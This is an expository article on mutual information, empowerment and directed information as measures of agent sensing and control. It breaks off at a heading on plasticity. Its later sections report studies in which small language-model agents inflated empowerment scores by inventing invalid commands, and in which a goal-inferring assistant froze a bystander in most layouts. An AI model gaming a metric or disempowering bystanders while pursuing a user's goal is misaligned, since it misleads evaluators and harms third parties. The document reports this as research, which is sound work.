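# Mutual information as a measure of sensing and control in agents: what it captures, where it fails, and the alternatives

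## An agent, its environment and the information between them

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It comes from information theory, the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers in artificial intelligence, artificial life and control theory also use it to describe agents, which are systems that sense their surroundings and act on them, such as animals, robots or thermostats. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) treat two capacities as basic to any agent: its observations can shape what it does, and its actions can shape what it observes next. They doubt that a machine is an agent if its inputs do not affect its outputs.

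Mutual information is attractive because it puts sensing and control on a common scale. Pixels and newtons cannot be compared directly, but an engineer can express in bits both how much a robot's camera picks up about a room and how much its arm can change there. Whether those bits actually measure sensing and control depends on which variables go into the formula and how the data were generated.

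### The loop as a causal diagram

The usual model divides time into steps and has four variables at each step. Wₜ is the state of the world outside the agent at step t, Oₜ is the agent's observation, Mₜ its internal state or memory, and Aₜ its action. For a thermostat these are the temperature of the room, the reading on the sensor, the stored setting with any earlier readings, and the heater's being on or off. Arrows run from causes to direct effects:

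```
Wₜ      →  Oₜ       the sensor
Oₜ, Mₜ  →  Aₜ       the choice of action
Oₜ, Mₜ  →  Mₜ₊₁     the update of memory
Wₜ, Aₜ  →  Wₜ₊₁     the world's response
```

The new state Wₜ₊₁ produces a new observation, and the loop repeats. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv drew the loop this way, with different letters, in *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*. Drawn out over time, the loop has no cycles, because an action can affect only later states. This diagram and the probability of each variable given its direct causes form a causal Bayesian network. The probability of a whole run is the product of these conditional probabilities. Given the current state and memory, one step contributes p(o|w) · p(a|o,m) · p(m′|o,m) · p(w′|w,a), where primes mark the next step.

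Only some of these factors are up to the agent. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on information-theoretic measures, treats the sensor and the world's response as part of the agent's embodiment, which limits how it can explore, act and learn. The policy is the rule, possibly involving chance, by which the agent chooses actions within those limits based on what it has observed.

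In this model, the world affects the action only through an observation. This does not make the model less general. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) proves that one can insert explicit sensor and action variables between an agent's memory and its environment without changing how either behaves. The model takes the boundary between agent and world as given, although van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, holds that where it lies depends on the observer.

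### Four quantities in bits

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty from learning another variable. Write H(X|Y) for the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Then:

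I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and a thermostat's sensor misreads it one time in ten, the uncertainty about the room is 1 bit before the reading and 0.47 bits after it. The mutual information I(W;O) is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is never negative, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and cannot exceed the entropy of either.

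Conditional mutual information applies the same subtraction when a third variable is already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Suppose the room has four equally likely states, cold or warm and dry or damp, and a better sensor identifies the state without error. Its reading gives 2 bits of information about the room. Someone who already knows whether the room is cold or warm (Z) has one of those bits, so the reading gives them only I(W;O|Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit more. Conditioning can also increase mutual information, when two variables give information about a third only in combination.

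Channel capacity belongs to a channel, a fixed rule p(y|x) that gives the probability of each output for each input. It is the most mutual information that the channel can carry, over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the capacity of a noisy channel as the highest rate at which information can get through it reliably. The sensor that is wrong one time in ten carries the most information when cold and warm are equally likely, so its capacity is C = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per reading.

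### Which variables stand for sensing and for control

Researchers have measured the mutual information between different pairs of variables in the loop. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, merge sensor and actuator into a single controller with state C. They measure the information the controller gathers as I(X;C), where X is the initial state of the system under control. They call control open-loop when I(X;C) is zero, and their example is a hand brake, which does the same thing whatever the car is doing. Below, a blind policy is one that chooses actions independently of the environment's state, and a sighted policy is one whose actions depend on that state.

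Other measures use the agent's memory or its actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measured sensing as the information that an agent's later memory holds about an earlier state of the world. Abel and colleagues measure the information between observations and actions. The choice matters for a thermostat that logs humidity but never uses it, because its memory holds information about the room's humidity while its actions hold none.

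Touchette and Lloyd measure control by I(X′;C|x), the information between the controller's state C and the system's next state X′ when the initial state x is known. They interpret it as the number of bits of accuracy with which fixing the control fixes the outcome. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, instead use the channel from actions to a later observation, because they want to count only the influence that the agent can itself perceive. They call the capacity of this channel empowerment. Abel and colleagues also measure from actions to observations, and *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) adopts their definitions. If a thermostat's heater also warms the flat upstairs, but the thermostat has no sensor there, any measure that ends at the thermostat's observations leaves out this effect on the state of the world.

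### Symmetry and the choice of inputs

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). The reading carries as much information about the room as the room does about the reading. Klyubin and colleagues, in their paper on empowerment, call the quantity "acausal" for this reason. A heater's state and a room's temperature could share half a bit because the cold switched on the heater or because the heater warmed the room. To tell sensing from control, we need the diagram and the order of events, which are not part of the mutual information.

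Mutual information also depends on how often each input occurs. In a house that is warm nine days in ten, the one-in-ten sensor reads "warm" 82% of the time. Its readings have an entropy of 0.68 bits, of which 0.47 bits come from the sensor's own error. By symmetry, I(W;O) = H(O) − H(O|W) = 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits. The sensor's error rate is unchanged, but it delivers less than half as much information as before. In a house that is always warm, even a perfect sensor would deliver no information.

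When measuring control, the inputs are the agent's own actions, so its policy sets their frequencies. A heater locked off for the summer shares no information with the temperature, however powerful it is. Capacity does not depend on the policy, because it is a property of the channel alone. But as Klyubin and colleagues point out, it assumes complete control over the input. Capacity therefore describes what an agent could do, which may be far from what it does.

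The formulas contain only probabilities, so relabelling the states of the room changes none of the figures. A bit of information about a fire in the kitchen therefore counts as much as a bit about the colour of the curtains.

### Why an action carries no more than the observations behind it

Processing cannot add information about a source. If X influences Z only through Y, so that the arrows run X → Y → Z, then

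I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data-processing inequality. An agent without memory has such a chain from world to observation to action, so I(Wₜ;Aₜ) ≤ I(Wₜ;Oₜ). The thermostat's reading carries 0.53 bits of information about the room, so the heater's state can carry at most 0.53 bits about it, however the sensor is wired to the heater.

For an agent with memory, the limit is the whole record of its observations, and if the agent acts at random, the record also includes its past actions. For example, suppose a walker who doesn't know where she started takes one step left or right, depending on a coin toss, and then sees where she is. She can work out her starting point only if she remembers which way she stepped.

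Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv compared evolved agents with this limit in *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*. Their agent lived on a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor showed which neighbouring cell had the strongest signal. It started anywhere in a square of 25 cells, an uncertainty of log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits, and moved for five steps. The researchers evolved controllers to maximise the information that the agent's memory then held about its starting cell. These controllers were deterministic and always began in the same internal state, so none could hold more information about the starting cell than its sensor had supplied. Controllers free to choose their moves clearly beat those that had to follow the signal, although the limit calculated for the signal-followers seemed to apply to them too. Their freedom of movement had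 apparently helped them make better use of a small memory, so an agent's actions may affect how well it does even when its task is only to sense.

### Seeing and doing

An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = x) means setting X to x, and X = x means observing that X has that value.

A garden sprinkler is the standard example, used for instance in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013). Somebody who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it has probably not rained, but somebody who turns it on by hand can infer neither. Suppose that dry and wet days are equally common, and that a gardener runs the sprinkler on 80% of dry days and 20% of wet ones. Then P(dry | on) = 0.8, while P(dry | do(on)) = 0.5, which is the same as P(dry). The intervention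 deletes the factor p(sprinkler | season) from the product of probabilities that describes the garden, sets the sprinkler to "on" in the remaining factors, and leaves them otherwise unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, also mentions "soft" interventions, after which the variable may still depend on others, whereas do(X = x) is a hard intervention.

In the gardener's records, the sprinkler and the season share 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information. If she set the sprinkler by tossing a coin, they would share none. The 0.28 bits help to predict the season from the sprinkler, but the sprinkler does not affect the season, so it would be a mistake to treat the figure as a measure of control. The same mistake is possible with any agent that responds to its surroundings, because its actions will correlate with things it senses but does not affect.

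Observed data on actions and later sensor readings are sometimes enough. Salge and colleagues allow their use if one can rule out a common cause and any influence of the later readings on the actions. Experimenters can rule out a common cause by choosing the input themselves, as Klyubin and colleagues did in their study of information flow through the environment. They set an agent's memory to a random state that depended on nothing else, so no earlier common cause could explain a match with its later memory. They let the agent move for 15 steps, wiped the memory, and checked at step 30 how much of the original content had returned. Agents with evolved controllers recovered some of it. When the memory was wiped, this information could only have been in the agent's position on the grid, so it had gone out through the actions and come back through the sensor.

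### Two switches and a light

A staircase has one light and two switches, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. The world sets one switch, D, and the agent sets the other, A. With 1 for "up" or "on" and 0 for "down" or "off", the light is Y = D xor A, where "xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match. In the loop's terms, D is the state of the world, A is the action, and Y is the resulting state. Touchette and Lloyd's test case, a controller that either flips a bit or leaves it alone, has the same form.

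A fair coin toss sets the world's switch D, so H(D) = 1 bit. Under a blind policy, the agent tosses a separate fair coin to choose A. Under the sighted policy, it looks at D and copies it, so A = D.

| Policy | D=0, A=0 | D=0, A=1 | D=1, A=0 | D=1, A=1 | Uncertainty about D once A is known | I(D;A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Sighted | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 bits | 1 bit |

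Someone who watched only the agent's switch could not tell the two policies apart, because A is up half the time under both. The policies differ only in how A correlates with D. If the agent copied a reading of D that was wrong one time in ten, I(D;A) would be 0.53 bits, as with the thermostat. If the world's switch were stuck in the up position, I(D;A) would be zero even for the sighted agent.

The sighted policy's single bit also doesn't show which switch affects the other. It would be the same if the agent's switch controlled the world's switch through a hidden wire. Intervening on the agent's switch distinguishes the two cases. If the agent only copies, P(D=1 | A=1) = 1 but P(D=1 | do(A=1)) = ½, because moving the agent's switch by hand doesn't change the world's coin. With the hidden wire, both probabilities would be 1.

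I(D;A) does not involve the light itself. It covers only what the agent takes in, as far as that shows in its action. A measure of agents also has to capture how much the agent can change with its switch and how much it does change under its policy. It should also show whether the agent acts for a purpose, such as keeping the stairs lit.

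## Empowerment: control as the capacity of the action channel

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect its own later observations, whatever it actually does. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a quantity that could guide any organism or robot without a designer specifying which states are good. They drew partly on the board game Othello, in which players do better on average when they have more moves available. But counting an agent's possible actions is not enough, because different actions may have the same result, and the same action may have different results on different occasions. They therefore treated the agent's actions as the input to a noisy channel and its later observation as the output.

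### The definition

Suppose an agent carries out a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ = (Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁), and then makes the observation Oₜ₊ₙ. Its body and surroundings fix the probability p(o|aⁿ) of each observation after each sequence. The agent's n-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Oₜ₊ₙ)

When empowerment is defined with mutual information, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before it starts. For agents that adjust later actions to what they observe, researchers use directed information instead, which accounts for feedback.

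Plain mutual information is not a suitable measure of control, because it is symmetric and depends on the agent's habits. The garden sprinkler, for example, shared information with the season without affecting it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv exclude such cases by removing the arrows from the world to the actions in the causal graph, as though the agent had free will. Any information the actions still share with the later observation must then have passed from the actions to the observation. They also take the maximum over all distributions of actions, so the result does not depend on how the agent usually acts.

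Whether two actions count as different depends on what the agent can sense. If someone reading a book senses only the page number, turning the page with her left hand has the same result as turning it with her right, but the results differ if she also feels her hands move.

### Grids with and without noise

Klyubin and colleagues worked out a simple case in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. An agent on an endless grid can move to one of the four neighbouring cells at each step or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its exact position. Because there is no noise, the action sequence completely determines the observation, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the observation. That entropy is highest when all reachable cells are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one route to each cell and choosing among these routes at random. Empowerment is then the logarithm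 of the number of distinguishable end states:

Eₙ = log₂(2n² + 2n + 1)

This gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for one step and log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits for five. There are 3,125 five-step sequences, but they lead to only 61 cells.

Now suppose that the floor is slippery. One time in five, a single step takes the agent to one of the other four cells it might have chosen, each with equal probability. Whatever the agent does, 1.12 bits of uncertainty about the result remain, so

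E₁ = 2.32 − 1.12 = 1.20 bits

The agent can still reach all five cells, but it has only about half as much control over which one it ends up in. If it slipped four times in five, each cell would be equally likely after every action, and its empowerment would be zero.

### The two switches

In the two-switch example, suppose that the agent sees only the light, Y = D xor A, and that the world's switch D is up with probability q. The light then matches the agent's switch with probability 1 − q and is the opposite with probability q. This is a binary symmetric channel, whose capacity is

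E = 1 − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For q = 0.1 the agent has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of empowerment. It has the same amount for q = 0.9, since the light is then just as reliable an indicator with the meaning reversed.

The agent's empowerment is zero when q = 0.5, even though moving its switch always changes the light. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, explains that when empowerment is zero, no policy is better than another at bringing about a particular observation. If the agent's goal is to turn the light on and it can't see D, it will succeed half the time, whatever it does.

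If the agent can see D, its empowerment is 1 bit. Capdepuy defines empowerment in a known context as the capacity averaged over the context's values. If D is down, the light copies the agent's switch, and if D is up, the light inverts it, so the channel has no noise either way. Capdepuy distinguishes two possible benefits of knowing the context: telling the effects of actions apart and choosing actions that suit the situation. Here the whole gain comes from telling effects apart, since an agent that sets its switch by a coin toss and looks at D only afterwards also gets the full bit.

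### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In these examples, the best choice is to use every distinct option equally often. For less regular channels, the maximum usually has to come from a numerical method. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published the standard one in 1972. Writing a for a whole action sequence, it runs as follows:

1. Give every sequence a positive probability p(a), for example the same for all.
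2. Calculate how often each observation would occur: r(o) = Σ p(a) p(o|a), summed over all sequences.
3. For each sequence, calculate how far its results differ from this average: g(a) = Σ p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / r(o)], summed over all observations.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power g(a), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the largest g(a) is close enough to the average Σ p(a) g(a).

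The average in step 5 is the mutual information for the current probabilities, so it is at most the capacity, while the largest g(a) is at least the capacity. The capacity therefore lies between the two, and the gap between them limits how large the error can be. The search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the capacity, because mutual information is a concave function of p(a).

For example, an agent in the middle of a corridor might have three actions. "Left" and "right" reliably take it to the matching end, while "jump" takes it to either end with equal probability.

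| Updates | p(left) | p(right) | p(jump) | Mutual information | Largest g(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 bits | 1 bit |

The results of jumping match the average exactly, so g(jump) = 0, while g(left) and g(right) are both 1. Each update therefore halves the weight of jumping relative to the other two actions. After 13 updates the gap is below 0.0001 bits, the precision that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used in their experiments. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit, and jumping adds nothing to it.

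The algorithm has to go through every sequence in each round. With five actions and ten steps, there are almost ten million of them.

### Evolving sensors and actuators

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used empowerment as the fitness function in two simulations of evolution. The agent moved on a grid with a signal source at the centre. In the first experiment, its possible movements were fixed, as on the grid above, and its sensor evolved. The sensor had up to 20 sampling points within a 21-by-21 square around the agent and reported which point had the strongest signal. Fitness was four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each sampling point. They repeated the experiment for six starting places, with at least ten runs of 1,000 generations for each.

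For an agent starting at the source, the best sensors gave 4.32 bits (log₂ 20), the most that 20 different readings can carry. A perfect position sensor would have given 5.36 bits (log₂ 41), so the number of readings was the limit. For an agent starting 20 cells away along both axes, the best sensors gave only 2.81 bits. Near the source, the best sensors roughly measured the agent's displacement from it, and farther away they measured the source's direction.

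The second experiment fixed the sensor, which had 16 possible readings, and let the set of movements evolve. Near the source, four different movements were enough to reach the maximum empowerment of 4 bits. At the three most distant starting places, the agent could not travel far enough in four steps to produce every reading, and its empowerment was again 2.81 bits. Evolution reduced its repertoire there to two or three movements. When the agent could make longer jumps, it reached 4 bits everywhere.

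Maximising empowerment thus fitted sensors and movements to each other and to the agent's location, without anyone specifying a task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also suggest that natural evolution favours higher empowerment. Their experiments cannot test this, because they chose empowerment as the fitness function.

### What an agent can do and what it does

Capdepuy calls empowerment a potential quantity and distinguishes it from the actual information flow, which is how much information the agent sends through the channel under the policy it follows. Empowerment depends on the agent's body and on the information available to the agent, but not on its policy.

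At the two switches, with D in view, the agent's empowerment is always 1 bit. If it sets its switch by tossing a fair coin, the actual flow to the light is also 1 bit. If it raises the switch one time in ten, the flow is 0.47 bits, and if it never touches the switch, the flow is zero. The flow is also zero under the sighted policy, because copying D keeps the light off all the time, and a light that never changes carries no information. This agent has complete control of the light and uses it constantly, so a low actual flow is not evidence of weak control.

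Capdepuy connects this to control engineering, which usually aims to make an outcome less uncertain. An agent that realises its full empowerment instead makes its surroundings vary with its actions. For a binary symmetric channel, the same number limits both how much information the agent's actions can carry to the outcome and how far the agent can reduce the outcome's entropy. If D is up one time in four and the agent cannot see it, the agent's empowerment is 0.19 bits. Leaving its switch alone reduces the entropy of the light from a maximum of 1 bit to 0.81 bits, also a difference of 0.19 bits.

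Empowerment therefore does not predict behaviour, except in an agent built to maximise it. Such an agent will seek out states where its empowerment is high, a rule Klyubin and colleagues sum up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

### Outcomes, horizons and resolution

Like mutual information itself, empowerment does not measure the value of outcomes. A panel that controls a hundred separate lamps gives its operator 100 bits of empowerment, far more than the 1 bit from a valve that can stop a flood. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine an animal in complete darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. This ability adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful. Survival is a partial exception, since a dead agent's actions all have the same effect. Eₙ falls when a predator is close enough to kill the agent within n steps, even if the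 agent has no explicit penalty for death.

The choice of horizon also affects the result. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits, depending on the cell, and ten-step empowerment from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. One-step empowerment depends only on the number of walls around a cell. Ten-step empowerment tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. But with enough steps, the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits in every cell and no longer distinguishes a crossroads from a dead end.

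Empowerment depends just as much on sensor resolution. The same researchers added a pushable box to the open grid. When the sensor reported the positions of both the agent and the box, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it. When the sensor reported only the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could push the box equally well.

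The problem is worse for continuous variables. Suppose a robot can place a slider anywhere on a rail one metre long. A sensor that reads its position to the nearest centimetre distinguishes about 100 positions, or 6.6 bits, and one that reads to the nearest millimetre distinguishes about 1,000, or 10 bits. Each doubling of the resolution adds a bit, and without noise there is no upper limit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, therefore recommend stating a fixed resolution or noise model and using the same one for every system in a comparison. They also object to ignoring the energy that actions use, and propose taking the maximum only over action distributions whose expected energy use stays within a given limit.

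### High empowerment without prediction

An agent can have a lot of control over its world without knowing much about it. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves this by constructing, for any whole number m, a world in which an agent has m bits of empowerment but gains no information about the hidden state of its environment. The agent never observes the hidden state, and its actions set m other bits that are unrelated to it. Conversely, an agent that sees the hidden state at the start but whose actions have no effect has perfect knowledge of that state and zero empowerment.

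In a third construction, the agent predicts perfectly without learning anything. It sets the variable it is supposed to predict to a constant and remembers only that it did so. In the two-switch example, this would be like cutting the power to the light. The agent could then predict that the light will be off without knowing anything about D.

In another of Csaky's calculations, an agent that maximises empowerment can either inspect a hidden 4-bit variable it needs for a task or set an irrelevant 8-bit one. It sets the irrelevant variable, which leaves it a 1-in-16 chance of guessing the one it needs. The paper is a working draft, and Csaky discloses that a language model helped to formulate theorems and draft proofs, but the constructions are short enough to check by hand. They show that an agent can have high empowerment and still predict poorly. Csaky designed them to produce that result,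 so they do not show how often it happens elsewhere.

### Estimating empowerment from samples

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires the channel probabilities p(o|aⁿ), but someone studying a real agent usually has only records of its actions and observations. In a small world, they can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each observation follows each action sequence. Counting fails when the observations are images or text, because almost every observation is unique.

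A common alternative is to train a neural network on a matching task. In the method known as InfoNCE, the network receives an action and K possible later observations. One of them really followed the action, and the others come from elsewhere in the data. The network gives each pair a score f(a,o), and training maximises the average of

log₂ [ e^f(a,o) / ((1/K) Σ e^f(a,oⱼ)) ]

where o is the true observation and the sum runs over all K candidates. The better the network picks out the true observation, the higher this average, which is a lower bound on the mutual information. Since the true observation is one of the candidates, the fraction cannot exceed K. With 1,024 candidates, the estimate therefore cannot exceed 10 bits, however much information the actions and observations share. Empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, so a lower bound for any one distribution is also a lower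 bound on empowerment.

Other estimators share InfoNCE's difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the distribution, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information from N samples can grow no faster than the logarithm of N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information.

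For example, suppose a record contains 100 different actions and each observation exactly matches its action. If the agent has a billion equally likely actions, the mutual information is about 30 bits. But an agent with only a million, and so about 20 bits, would almost certainly produce the same kind of record, because 100 random choices from a million rarely include a repeat. A method that must be correct for both agents therefore cannot report 30 bits from such a record.

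Experimenters who choose the actions themselves know H(A) in advance, so they only have to show that the observations leave little uncertainty about the action. They can do this with far fewer samples by using a program that guesses the action from the observation. This method is not available when the agent chooses its own actions from an unknown distribution.

### Empowerment of language-model agents

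*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies InfoNCE to language models that act by writing text, for instance to navigate websites. The aim was to assess an agent's abilities without designing tasks and scoring the results. The method, EELMA, converts observations and actions into numerical vectors and trains two scoring functions. One measures how well an observation and an action together predict a later observation, and the other measures how well the first observation predicts it alone. The difference between the two scores estimates what the action contributes to the prediction.

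They estimate the mutual information under the agent's own policy, not the capacity. They call this quantity "effective empowerment", and it corresponds to Capdepuy's actual flow. They did calculate capacities for a small grid and for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between rods. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below capacity, and their rewards declined.

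The researchers could calculate the correct values in text versions of these two games, and the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. When the researchers reworded the descriptions of the game states, counting was typically off by 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13 bits. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

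Song and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four simulated websites. On three of them, effective empowerment correlated strongly with reward (0.83 to 0.94), though they compared only four models. On the fourth, a shopping site, they found no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Across all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39. Qwen's effective empowerment was surprisingly high on one site because 40% of its runs ended up on the real internet, where its actions had varied but irrelevant effects. In a customer-service test, small models raised their empowerment scores by making up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages.

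The method picked out some important moments. On a site where the agent had to find a password and log in, typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09 bits. The true value can't be negative, so the second figure also roughly indicates the estimation error. Both scores come from lower bounds, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound.

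### When helping one agent disempowers another

One agent's actions can also change another's empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. Neither objective included the bystander. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode, with its value when the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant, and the table gives the share in which the bystander lost empowerment.

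| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% is the clearest result. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and froze the bystander for three steps at a time. The assistant trained on empowerment had less reason to do this, because its calculation already assumed a bystander that moved at random. The figures near 50% are harder to interpret because the paper counts any loss, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would also score about 50%.

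Some of the losses involved no interference. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had nothing to gain from it. The researchers also tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. Training on the sum also significantly reduced the user's reward.

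## Directed information and plasticity: separating what comes in from what goes out

Empowerment in its original form describes an agent that chooses all its actions in advance. Most agents adjust their actions to what they observe, so information flows both from actions to later observations and from observations to later actions. The mutual information between the full sequences of actions and observations is the sum of these two flows, so it cannot show how much of the total is sensing and how much is control.

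For example, a player tosses a coin to decide whether to press a left or a right button. An arrow then appears, pointing left or right at random, and she presses the button it points to. Finally, a lamp lights up on the side she pressed first. If she misreads one arrow in ten, the mutual information between her two presses and the two things she sees is 1.53 bits. The lamp contributes 1 bit because it always matches her first press, and the arrow contributes 0.53 bits because her second press usually matches it. If she instead reads every arrow correctly but the lamp lights up on the wrong side one time in ten, the total is again 1.53 bits. The mutual information is the same even though she controls the lamp better in the first case and responds to the arrow better in the second.

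### Massey's directed information

Directed information measures what comes in separately from what goes out. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hans Marko, who from the 1960s studied communication between two parties that both send and receive. Marko applied his theory to the behaviour of two monkeys. In a pattern he called "dictator", one monkey's actions were harder to predict than the other's, and they influenced the other monkey more than its actions influenced the first.

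James Massey gave the measure its present form in 1990. Suppose that each step consists of an action followed by an observation. The directed information from n actions to n observations is

I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹), summed over i from 1 to n

Here Aⁱ stands for the first i actions and Oⁱ⁻¹ for the observations before the i-th. Each term is the drop in uncertainty about one observation from learning the actions so far, for someone who already knows the earlier observations. Ordinary mutual information splits into very similar terms:

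I(Aⁿ; Oⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁿ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹)

The only difference is that every term now contains all n actions, including those that come after the observation. Directed information leaves out these later actions, which cannot have affected the observation but contain information about it if the agent responds to what it sees.

In the opposite direction, an action can respond only to observations that came before it:

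I(Oⁿ → Aⁿ) = Σ I(Oⁱ⁻¹; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹)

In 2005, James and Peter Massey proved that the two directed parts always add up to the total:

I(Aⁿ; Oⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) + I(Oⁿ → Aⁿ)

This is the conservation law of directed information. For two steps, it takes two lines to prove, by splitting the total one variable at a time:

I(A₁,A₂; O₁,O₂) = I(A₁,A₂; O₁) + I(A₁,A₂; O₂|O₁)
= I(A₁; O₁) + I(A₂; O₁|A₁) + I(A₁,A₂; O₂|O₁)

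The middle term, I(A₂; O₁|A₁), is the flow from the first observation to the second action. The other two make up the flow from actions to observations. At the machine, A₁ and A₂ are the presses, O₁ is the arrow and O₂ is the lamp:

| Term | Player misreads one arrow in ten | Lamp is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| First press to arrow, I(A₁; O₁) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Presses to lamp, I(A₁,A₂; O₂\|O₁) | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
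| Arrow to second press, I(O₁; A₂\|A₁) | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Total | 1.53 bits | 1.53 bits |

The law holds only if one of the two variables comes first in every step. If a lamp immediately repeats a single random press, the press and the lamp share 1 bit, all of which flows from the press to the lamp. Counting the present step in both directions would give 2 bits. Tsur and colleagues call the double-counted part "instantaneous information". Transfer entropy, a related measure, leaves out the present step and usually includes only a limited number of past steps.

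Because directed information conditions on earlier observations, it also measures control that an agent gains by learning. In the two-switch example, an agent that cannot see the world's switch D has no empowerment over the light if D is equally likely to be up or down. But if D stays in the same position for a second step, the agent's first action and the resulting light together reveal D, so the second light depends on the second action in a known way. If the agent chooses each action by tossing a coin, the first term of the directed information is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit.

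### Empowerment with feedback

Capdepuy used directed information to extend empowerment to agents that react to what they observe. In the notation used here, his closed-loop empowerment is

E = max over policies of I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ)

where the policy may choose each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.

Ordinary mutual information would not work here, because an agent could raise it just by copying. Tsur and colleagues give an example in which each element of one sequence repeats the previous element of the other. Similarly, a coin toss might turn a lamp on or off at every step while an agent, whose buttons are disconnected, always presses the one that matches the lamp's last state. Over ten steps, the agent's actions and observations share 9 bits of mutual information. The directed information from its actions to the lamp is correctly zero, and all 9 bits flow from the lamp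 to its actions.

Closed-loop empowerment also counts every observation along the way, whereas the original definition counts only the last. On the open grid with five possible moves, an agent can send 5 × log₂ 5 = 11.61 bits to its next five positions, but only 5.93 bits to the final one. Abel and colleagues state that the closed-loop measure reduces to the original when agents must choose all their actions in advance. But their proof uses all n observations, so the two measures differ on this grid even with that restriction.

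### Plasticity as the flow from observations to actions

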